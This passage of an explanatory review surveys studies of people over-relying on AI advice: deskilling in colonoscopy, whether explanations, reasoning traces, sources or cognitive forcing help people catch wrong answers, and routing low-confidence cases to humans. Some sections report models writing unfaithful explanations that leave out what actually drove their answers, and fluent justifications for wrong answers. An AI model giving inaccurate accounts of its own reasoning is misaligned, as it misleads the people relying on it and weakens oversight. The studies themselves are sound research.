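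Early good experience with an AI may also make people over-rely on it. Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to believe the rest. The experiment had no group that saw an early mistake, so the size of this effect is unknown. But Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting experiments showed that people become less willing to use a model after seeing it make mistakes, and a flawless start would delay that. Beginners are also less confident in their own judgment. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the least experienced radiologists typically rated the AI's accuracy at nine out of ten and their own skill at two.

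A language model's wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones, and Liu and colleagues cite research in which people mistook fluency and length for accuracy. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent wording strengthens automation bias in doctors, but found no study that had tested this. An explanation can have a similar effect by making a wrong answer look well reasoned.

### Does long use erode skill?

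A person who relies on an AI for months may also get worse at the task without it. Their score when working alone would then drop, and they could catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that, in late 2021, began using an AI to point out growths. It covered only examinations done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The same 19 doctors did all of them, and each had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

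Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. Budzyń and Romańczyk told The Hospitalist that the fall appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, which they took as a sign of "a genuine change in behavior". In a comment quoted by Scimex, Omer Ahmad of University College London, who was not involved, called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

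The main objection is that a before-and-after comparison can't separate the AI's effect from anything else that changed. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the clinics may have been busier. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that once the centres had the AI, they randomly assigned colonoscopies to use it or not. This makes patients examined with and without the AI in the same months comparable, but it doesn't make either group comparable with earlier patients. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex, but they could adjust only for what the records contained. A stronger study would also have followed doctors who worked without AI throughout.

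Even if the AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Doctors who have done thousands of colonoscopies seem unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma within three months. They may have looked less carefully because they were used to a machine pointing growths out, and that habit might reverse quickly without the AI. The study can't distinguish between these explanations or show whether the fall lasted. It also included no trainees, who might never develop the skill in the first place.

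A hospital that keeps the AI switched on could still benefit overall. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 685 patients in which a similar system raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Doctors' weaker unaided performance would matter when the system is unavailable, or when it misses a growth that the doctor would once have seen.

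## Why explanations can make people accept wrong advice

People accept some of an AI's mistakes because they have little to check its advice against. One proposed remedy is an explanation, meaning anything that comes with a recommendation to say why the AI made it. Researchers have mostly tested three kinds:

- **Feature highlights** mark the parts of a case that most affected the AI's answer, such as words in a review or areas of a scan. One way to find them is to cover a small patch of an image, record how much the AI's score changes, and repeat this across the whole image.
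- **Written rationales** argue for the answer in ordinary language. Often a language model writes them after the answer already exists, and it need not be the model that gave the answer.
- **Reasoning traces** are the text that some language models produce before their answer, which reads like someone working through the problem.

### The argument for explanations

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

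1. An explanation shows the grounds for the AI's advice.
2. People can judge whether those grounds are good.
3. So people will notice bad advice and override it.

Explanations have helped people notice a model's mistake at least once. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites a healthcare model that had learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The model displayed the effect of each factor, so medical experts could see this rule and suspect that something was wrong. But those experts were examining an explanation of the whole model. Someone deciding a single case usually gets an explanation of one recommendation and has much less time.

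The argument that explanations help people notice bad advice also assumes that bad advice comes with visibly bad reasons. But an AI can give sensible-looking reasons for a wrong answer.

### Does an explanation show how the AI reached its answer?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the AI actually produced its answer. Written rationales are not guaranteed to be faithful. For the experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer to a factual question was correct, and separately why the wrong answer was correct. ChatGPT wrote a fluent paragraph for each.

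Reasoning traces seem more promising because they come before the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested this by inserting reasoning into several models' traces, which changed their answers. But when asked to explain the changed answers, the models left out the inserted reasoning in over 90% of the cases with the most extreme hints. A rationale written afterwards can therefore omit what determined the answer.

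A right answer also doesn't prove that the model's reasoning trace is sound. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on school-level maths problems, each paired with the trace of an unrelated problem. The models still solved 82% of new problems of the kind they were trained on, but never produced a valid trace. Because their training was unusual, the result doesn't show that ordinary traces are meaningless.

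How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends on what the reader wants from it. A doctor needs a faithful explanation to discover that a model relies on a bad rule, as with asthma, but an unfaithful one may be enough to check a single answer. For example, a valid proof supports a mathematical result whatever process produced it, as long as the reader can follow the proof. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* similarly distinguishes information about how a system reached its advice from evidence about the case itself, and suggests that only the evidence helps people tell whether the advice is right.

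### Do people notice what is wrong with an explanation?

People have to read an explanation before it can persuade them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), online participants predicted from grades and other records whether university students would graduate or drop out. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the opposite answer in one explanation, and 87% of the participants who saw that explanation missed the instruction.

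This was the easiest case of the set, and the AI had just agreed with all of those participants, so they had little reason to read on. Throughout the study, people spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. That saves effort, but it means people are least likely to pay attention to an explanation when they and the AI have made the same mistake.

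When the AI disagreed with a person's answer, the format of the explanation seemed to matter more than its content. Written text, bar charts and coloured highlights in the data table all gave the same information. Compared with no explanation, text multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 6.5 and bar charts by about 4.9, while highlights had no clear effect. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read text switched in 77% of cases when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. Spillner and colleagues had planned a different study and explored these patterns afterwards. The estimates are also rough, and the one for text could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 22.

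Even people who look for errors miss many of them. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture, a short moral scenario, and an AI's verdict with step-by-step reasoning. They had planted errors in some of the reasoning, and they asked each person whether the reasoning they saw contained one.

| What was wrong with the reasoning | People who reported an error |
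|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% |
| A missing step | 39% |
| An invented detail | 66% |
| A contradiction | 69% |

People who missed the error agreed with the verdict about as much as people who had read sound reasoning. Confident wording, such as "definitely" or "it is evident that", made readers less likely to report an error (41%, compared with 47% for neutral wording). Missing steps were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined six models' normal reasoning. Some of the missing steps may have seemed too obvious to state, and moral questions have no answer to look up, so readers might detect errors more often in other cases. But they might detect fewer in ordinary use, where people are rarely asked whether the reasoning contains an error.

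People are more careful when an explanation has a visible flaw. In one example from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, the wrong answer was that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but the explanation included figures of about 213 million people for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, 83% when it was consistent and about 73% when there was no explanation.

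Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. People who read the other nine accepted wrong answers more often than people who read no explanation. The argument for explanations is weakest when they contain no contradiction, because a language model can write a consistent explanation for a wrong answer.

### The experiment that changed expectations

Before 2020, several studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in nearly all of them the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people who saw the AI's advice with explanations 75%.

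With an AI that good, anything that makes people accept more advice will improve their decisions, even if they accept it blindly. For a yes-or-no decision, if the AI is right in a share *p* of cases:

change in accuracy = *p* × rise in acceptance of right advice − (1 − *p*) × rise in acceptance of wrong advice

Suppose an explanation makes people accept 10 percentage points more of the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong. People's accuracy rises by 7.4 points if the AI is right 87% of the time, but doesn't change if the AI is right half the time. The earlier studies could not distinguish explanations that helped people judge advice from explanations that merely persuaded them to accept it.

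Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Some online workers read 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews and judged whether each was positive or negative. They learned after each decision whether they had been right. The AI was right on 84% of each set, and people in a pilot study had scored 87% on the beer reviews and 85% on the book reviews. Other workers answered 20 questions from the law school admission test, on which the AI scored 65% and people in the pilot 67%. About 100 people took part in each condition.

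Everyone who worked with the AI saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. No software at the time could write reasonable explanations for the law questions, so the researchers adapted rationales from a test-preparation book and wrote matching arguments for the wrong options.

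People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their results. On the beer reviews in the main experiment, people alone scored 82%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw highlights supporting its answer scored 88%.

On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These opposite effects don't show in the flat averages. The paper's abstract says that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations whether or not they were correct, but on the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people found the AI's mistakes on book reviews obvious and learned from the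 feedback to be wary of the AI.

When the researchers coded a sample of written comments, only 5% of the people who had seen explanations described using them to check the AI's reasoning, which was their intended purpose. About 9% used the highlights to skim the review faster. On the beer reviews, people who saw better explanations, with highlights chosen by a person, made no more accurate decisions than people who saw only the AI's confidence, although more of them called its help useful (70% compared with 57%).

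The experiment compared explanations with a display of the AI's confidence, so it does not show whether explanations help people who see only a recommendation. The participants were also not experts in anything they judged. Still, the experiment showed that an explanation can make people more likely to accept advice without making them better at judging it. This fits the 2024 meta-analysis, which found no average benefit from explanations.

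### Newer experiments with language models

A language model can now write a detailed rationale for almost any answer, which the software of 2020 could not. In the experiment from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people each answered eight factual questions after seeing an AI's answer, which was right half the time. When the AI gave no sources, adding a written explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Agreement with wrong answers was high even without an explanation because the researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot.

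The explanations also seemed to satisfy people's curiosity, which would leave them little reason to keep checking. Among people who saw a wrong answer, 65% wanted to ask a follow-up question when it came without an explanation, compared with 28% when it came with one. Those who saw an explanation were also more confident in their own final answer.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested explanations on a less obscure task, judging whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. The 240 participants, in Germany and Austria, got advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. They followed 74.6% of the right advice when it came with explanations, compared with 69.9% when it didn't. They overrode 37.7% of the wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference small enough to be chance.

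Accuracy rose by about 3 points, as the formula above predicts (0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3). If the AI had been right only half the time, the same changes in behaviour would have raised accuracy by 1.2 points. The researchers had counted any rise in correct decisions as more appropriate reliance, so the result supported their hypothesis. But they conclude that the explanations did not help people distinguish right advice from wrong. Even the most accurate group scored 66.9%, below the AI's 75%.

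Half of the participants also saw two separate verdicts behind the AI's advice, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications. When the two agreed, seeing them led people to follow more of the right advice (80.0% rather than 70.8%) but override less of the wrong advice (25.0% rather than 37.5%). The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its verdicts agreed, so agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right. Both verdicts came from the same model, but people may have treated them as independent opinions, a form of correlation neglect. The experiment can't establish that this was the reason for the effect.

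Explanations can affect confidence without affecting decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 students tried to find the missing panel in visual patterns. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could change their answer after each.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
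| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made the students more accurate but no more confident, while seeing an explanation raised only their confidence. The explanations were either written rationales or heat maps of the parts of the image that influenced the AI's answer. The experiment had so few students that it could have missed a small gain in accuracy from the explanations.

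### A closer look at reasoning traces

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether reasoning traces help people who cannot easily check an answer themselves. High-school graduates each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1 to maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

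Five groups of 25 people took part. One saw only the answer. Another also saw the full reasoning trace, and a third saw a short summary of it, which is closer to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users. For the last two groups, a different model wrote the explanation. One group saw a one-sided justification of the answer, and the other saw arguments for and against it.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
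|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The paper also gives precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, the share of right answers that people accepted. When half of the answers are right, these imply a second set of figures for wrong answers:

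wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

For reasoning traces, this gives an acceptance rate for wrong answers of about 55% (76.0% × 42.1% ÷ 57.9%), compared with about 53% for no explanation, 58% for the one-sided justification and 47% for arguments for and against. By these figures, traces raised acceptance of right answers from about 61% to 76% and of wrong ones from about 53% to 55%. The two sets of figures don't quite match, but both show a large rise for right answers and almost none for wrong ones.

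According to the abstract, traces and one-sided justifications are "persuasive but not informative", and only arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong. Yet people who saw traces made exactly as many correct judgements as people who saw both sides. The two groups made different kinds of mistakes. Traces led people to accept more of the right answers, while arguments for and against also led them to reject more of the wrong ones.

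The paper's main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Of the five groups, the one that saw no explanation had the highest false trust, at 47.3%. Palod and colleagues nevertheless write that traces and justifications increased it. They attribute the high figure without explanations to participants' limited knowledge, but even if that is the reason, false trust was still lower in the groups that saw explanations.

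The favourable result for arguments on both sides is also uncertain. Acceptance of wrong answers fell from 54% to 47%, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop amounts to about seven answers. Chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 14 points between two groups of that size, and more if some people are more trusting than others. The only changes close to that limit are the rises of about 14 points in acceptance of right answers with traces and with one-sided justifications. The results include no significance tests.

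In one example from the paper, the AI had solved an integral correctly. The "against" argument listed mistakes someone could make on this kind of problem, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but did not point to one in the answer. A list like this can be written for any answer, so it may encourage general doubt more than it exposes particular errors. Bansal and colleagues had tried something similar by highlighting the evidence for both possible answers when their AI was unsure. People then followed the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

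Palod and colleagues also asked whether each explanation had helped people understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83% of the one-sided justifications, which a different model had written afterwards, but for only 57% of the traces, the text the AI itself had produced while working towards its answer. This suggests that people are poor judges of whether an explanation shows how an AI reached its answer.

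An unconvincing trace seems to have been more useful to people judging an answer than a convincing one. When people called a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they did not, they accepted only 36% of answers and judged 67% correctly.

### When rationales did help

In another of their experiments, Cohen and colleagues found a large benefit from written rationales. They gave 80 students ten law school admission questions each, with advice from ChatGPT-5 that was right on six. Students who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%. Those who also saw its rationale scored 72.5%, more than the AI's 60%.

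With the rationales, students agreed with 89.2% of the AI's right answers, up from 62.5%, and found the correct answer in 47.5% of the cases where the AI was wrong, up from 27.5%. Each group had 20 students, who each saw four wrong answers, so the second gain is from 22 to 38 correct decisions out of 80. No group answered the questions without the AI, so the experiment can't show that students did better with the AI than they would have done alone.

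One possible reason is that a law question and its rationale are both text. A student can compare each step of the argument with the passage, but has to translate a written account of a visual puzzle back into shapes. In the same researchers' larger puzzle experiment, students who read the AI's rationales recovered from only 16.2% of its mistakes, the lowest rate of any group, though the differences between groups could have been due to chance.

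The match between task and explanation can't be the whole reason. Another group of students scored only 55.5% with the expert-written rationales from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, which were also written explanations of text. Bansal and colleagues had found no significant benefit from them either. ChatGPT-5's rationales may simply have been better, or easier to check. Their result is a promising exception until someone repeats the experiment with more people.

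### More acceptance, but not clearly better judgement

The newer experiments that measured acceptance directly can be compared by how far each explanation changed it, in percentage points:

| Experiment | Explanation | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | Written rationale | +11.0 | +4.6 |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Written rationale | +4.7 | +2.3 |
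| Palod and colleagues | Reasoning trace | +14.6 | −0.2 |
| Palod and colleagues | Summary of the trace | +5.6 | −3.2 |
| Palod and colleagues | One-sided justification | +13.6 | +3.8 |
| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for and against | +7.3 | −7.3 |

People accepted right advice more often every time, and with all three one-sided rationales they also accepted wrong advice more often, though the increase was smaller. If this difference is real, explanations help people a little to tell right advice from wrong. But the difference was not significant in the car experiment, and Palod and colleagues' groups were too small to show whether it is real.

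An explanation that only makes people agree with the AI more often can bring their score closer to the AI's but not above it, because people can beat the AI's score only by correctly overriding it.

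## Evidence and prompts that help people catch errors

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation helps people recognise an AI's mistakes only if it lets them check the AI's answer more easily than they could work it out themselves. The paper calls this property verifiability. An explanation can show exactly how the AI reached its answer and still not be verifiable in this sense.

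### Explanations that people can and can't check

Suppose someone has to say whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. An AI answers yes and draws the route. Finding a route in a large maze may mean trying many dead ends, but following a drawn one is quick. If the line never crosses a wall, the AI is right. Without the drawing, the person would have to trust the AI or solve the maze.

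Now suppose a film review praises the special effects and the theme, then complains about the characters and concludes that the film was terrible. The AI labels the review as positive and highlights the phrases that most influenced it, such as the praise. These phrases seem to support the label, and a reader can discover the error only by reading the whole review, which is the work the AI was supposed to save.

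Highlighted text is sometimes useful. For example, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source saying that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm settles the question of where he was born.

Many explanations allow only a partial check of an answer. If a route drawn through a maze crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but the maze may have another way out. The explanation also has to fit the question. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one exit does little to verify the answer, and Fok and Weld expect people would need to see the shortest route to each.

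When people can check answers, even a poor AI can help. Fok and Weld give the example of sorting pictures into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If people can always tell when it is right, they can accept those answers and work out the rest themselves:

team's accuracy = AI's accuracy + (1 − AI's accuracy) × person's accuracy

Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would reach 82%, and someone who is right 50% of the time alone would reach 55%, both of which count as synergy.

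To support their argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In 24 of them, it did not. Of those, 21 showed no synergy, and in the other three, people had also achieved synergy with only the AI's answer and confidence. All five results with checkable explanations showed synergy. The pattern is striking, but five results are few, and Fok and Weld judged which explanations were checkable after the results were known.

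The argument also implies that explanations will often fail. Nobody can check a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, because the answer depends on events that haven't happened yet. In medicine, an explanation may reveal that an AI diagnosed lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. But the patient may still have cancer, so the doctor has to read the scan from scratch.

### When checking is worth the effort

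Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice people make by weighing effort against benefits. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked. Accepting it takes no effort but risks a mistake. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier. Judging a written argument about a reading-comprehension question may take as much effort as answering the question, so people have little reason to check.

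In five experiments, 731 online participants had to find which of a maze's four possible exits was the true one. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time and was about as accurate as people working alone. When it was wrong, its route went through a wall.

The table shows how much each change reduced over-reliance. The estimates are in the units of a statistical model, not percentage points, so they are useful mainly for comparing the changes.

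| Change | Maze | Reduction in over-reliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing the AI's route | Easy (10 × 10) | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Drawing the AI's route | Medium (25 × 25) | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Drawing the AI's route | Hard (50 × 50) | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Drawing the route instead of describing it in words | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Drawing the route instead of describing it in words | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
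| Paying 50 cents instead of 1 cent per correct maze | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

Drawing the route produced a clear drop in over-reliance only in the hard mazes, where it saved the most work and also made people more accurate. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information, but people had to trace each step through the maze themselves. These directions reduced over-reliance no more than giving no explanation.

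In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. The group was small, but the result suggests that people reject a wrong answer if the mistake is obvious enough.

Participants also valued help that was easier to check. When they could choose between more pay and more help, they gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a drawn route than for written directions.

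These experiments show that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Every wrong answer came with a route that passed through a wall, so anyone who followed the route would find the mistake.

### Fact-checking with Google DeepMind's assistant

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested a more realistic task at Google DeepMind, judging whether AI-written sentences were accurate. They took 1,918 sentences from replies Google's Gemini gave to real users. They treated the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as the correct answer.

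Their AI fact-checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and used the most common verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual online workers. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the workers' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore used the workers' majority verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest. This raised accuracy to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct verdicts than the AI alone.

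They chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new sentences. But a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone.

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences on which it had low confidence. They compared ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's work. "Evidence" here means the quotations the AI selected, with links to their sources. The table gives the accuracy of individual workers on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

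| What people saw | All sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| All of these plus the AI's confidence | No clear change | 84% | Clearly worse |
| Verdict and confidence only | No clear change | Clearly better | Clearly worse |
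| One case for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate" | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The figure of 45% is calculated from the others in its row and the AI's accuracy on these sentences.

Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict made people about 15 points more accurate when the AI was right and about 16 points less accurate when it was wrong. Seeing search results and evidence helped less when the AI was right but did no harm when it was wrong, and it was the only form of help that clearly improved accuracy overall.

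Jain and colleagues suggest that the evidence an AI finds may be useful even when its verdict is wrong. An AI can find the right quotation but misread it. Someone who sees the quotation without the AI's conclusion has to interpret it for themselves.

People also spent longer on each sentence with any form of assistance than without it, and longest when they saw only search results.

The researchers then gave search results and evidence to a larger group and took the majority verdict on each sentence. They again used people's verdicts only where the AI was unsure.

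| Arrangement | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority verdict of people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with low-confidence sentences judged by unaided people | 89.3% |
| AI, with low-confidence sentences judged by people who saw evidence | 91.3% |

The last row shows clear synergy, but practice may explain part of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, because the larger group included people who had taken part in earlier rounds. Individually, they were right on 75.1% of the low-confidence sentences. In a later round, people with no help reached 74.1%, up from 67.3%.

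By that round, evidence no longer made a clear difference. Leaving the low-confidence sentences to people gave an overall accuracy of 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% without it. Seeing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, reduced people's accuracy on those sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

The benefit of sending uncertain cases to people therefore held up better than the benefit of showing them evidence. Evidence helped less practised groups tested at about the same time, so the effect was probably real, but it may fade as people get better at the task. Without the routing, people didn't match the AI's accuracy, whatever help they had.

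Paying for accuracy also had a different effect here than in the mazes. Some workers could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right. The bonus made unaided people more accurate on the sentences that the AI got wrong (67.1%, compared with 61.4% without it), but people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still over-relied on it. People who try harder can see that a maze route goes through a wall, but they may still miss a persuasive factual error.

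### Sources beside a chatbot's answer

Most chatbots present any sources alongside a verdict and an explanation, so people rarely see the evidence alone. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* tested explanations and sources separately, varying whether an answer came with an explanation and whether it came with links to three real, generally accurate web pages. The last column assumes that half of the AI's answers are right, as they were in the experiment.

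| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Sources alone made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers again, from 68.2% to 76.9%.

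Few people opened the links. When the answer was wrong, 27.9% opened at least one link if the answer had no explanation, and 22.1% did if it had one. If the whole 10-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers came from people who opened a source, about a third of them changed their answer because of it. This is plausible, since 45 participants wrote that they had gone against the AI when the sources contradicted it. But others said that links made an answer seem more credible, so bad links could make people more trusting.

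Some explanations contained contradictions that made readers more careful. These contradictions are even easier to check than sources, because readers don't have to leave the page.

People look at evidence much more often when it is close at hand. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to check, each with an AI's verdict and its level of certainty. Participants could open two documents in the same window with a click. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. All participants could use the verdict or say the claim needed more research.

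Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Explanations seemed to replace some of this reading. Among people who got no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who got one.

| What people saw besides the documents | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |
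| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the AI's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between the three groups were small enough to be due to chance. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't have to lead to over-reliance when people can easily see the evidence.

That conclusion needs some caution because everyone in the experiment had the documents, so there was no comparison group to show how much they helped. Participants could also reject a verdict without giving one of their own, which made rejecting it easier than in most experiments. The same experiment appears in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, so it is not separate support for that thesis.

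Evidence can mislead people too. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Some participants then judged reliability by the style of the text and took statistics as a good sign.

### Making people think before they see the advice

Besides showing evidence that helps people check the AI's answer, a system can make it harder to accept that answer without thinking. It can do this with a cognitive forcing function, a step added at the moment of decision to interrupt a quick, automatic judgement. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and a pause before settling on a diagnosis.

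Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three with an AI that gave nutrition advice:

- **Decide first:** people gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could change theirs.
- **Wait:** people saw the AI's answer only after 30 seconds.
- **Ask:** people saw the AI's answer only if they clicked a button.

The 199 online participants had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a photographed meal and choose a similar-tasting replacement with fewer. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time, and its suggestions came with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. The comparison groups saw the suggestions and estimates immediately, sometimes with the AI's confidence.

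The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace. It combines the three forcing designs because they did not differ significantly from one another.

| | No AI | AI's advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |
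| Correct when the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance but did not remove it. When the AI was wrong, people who used it still did much worse than people without an AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

The last row, a rough calculation from the first two, suggests why. Cognitive forcing made people about 19 points more accurate when the AI was wrong, but about 5 points less accurate when it was right. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the loss cancelled most of the gain. Vasconcelos and colleagues also object that these designs reduce reliance on right answers as well as wrong ones.

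Cognitive forcing would improve overall accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time, assuming that the gain when the AI is wrong and the loss when it is right don't change with the AI's accuracy. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, it would lower overall accuracy by nearly four percentage points.

Newer experiments with other methods show the same trade-off. Jain and colleagues found that showing people a case for each verdict avoided over-reliance but gave them no benefit when the AI was right. They also cite 2025 research suggesting that splitting a decision into visible steps can reduce blind acceptance but may lead people to reject good advice.

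Another drawback of deciding first is that people may stick to their own answer when it is wrong, as the radiologists who read the knee scans usually did.

People also disliked some of the extra effort. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants rated systems with cognitive forcing as more complex than those without it (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). Average trust and willingness to use the system were also slightly lower, but those differences could have been due to chance. The participants who liked and trusted the system most did worst when the AI was wrong. A hospital that picks the design its doctors prefer might therefore choose one that makes mistakes harder to catch.

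Cognitive forcing helped people identify the right ingredient whether or not they enjoyed demanding mental work. But on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, accuracy on questions the AI got wrong rose clearly only among people who enjoyed such work, from 2% to 11%.

A hospital could limit these drawbacks by using cognitive forcing only when the AI is unsure. In the DeepMind study, the AI was wrong on about 40% of the low-confidence sentences, well above the 21% at which forcing would start to help in the nutrition task. The tasks are too different for that threshold to apply exactly, but forcing is more likely to be worthwhile where the AI often makes mistakes.

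## Dividing decisions between the person and the AI

A person with the final say improves on the AI only if more than half of their overrides are right. Three circumstances make this more likely:

- **The person is stronger on a recognisable group of cases,** such as the sentences on which Google DeepMind's fact-checking AI had low confidence.
- **The person has information that the AI lacks,** such as a defendant's mental health in the bail decisions.
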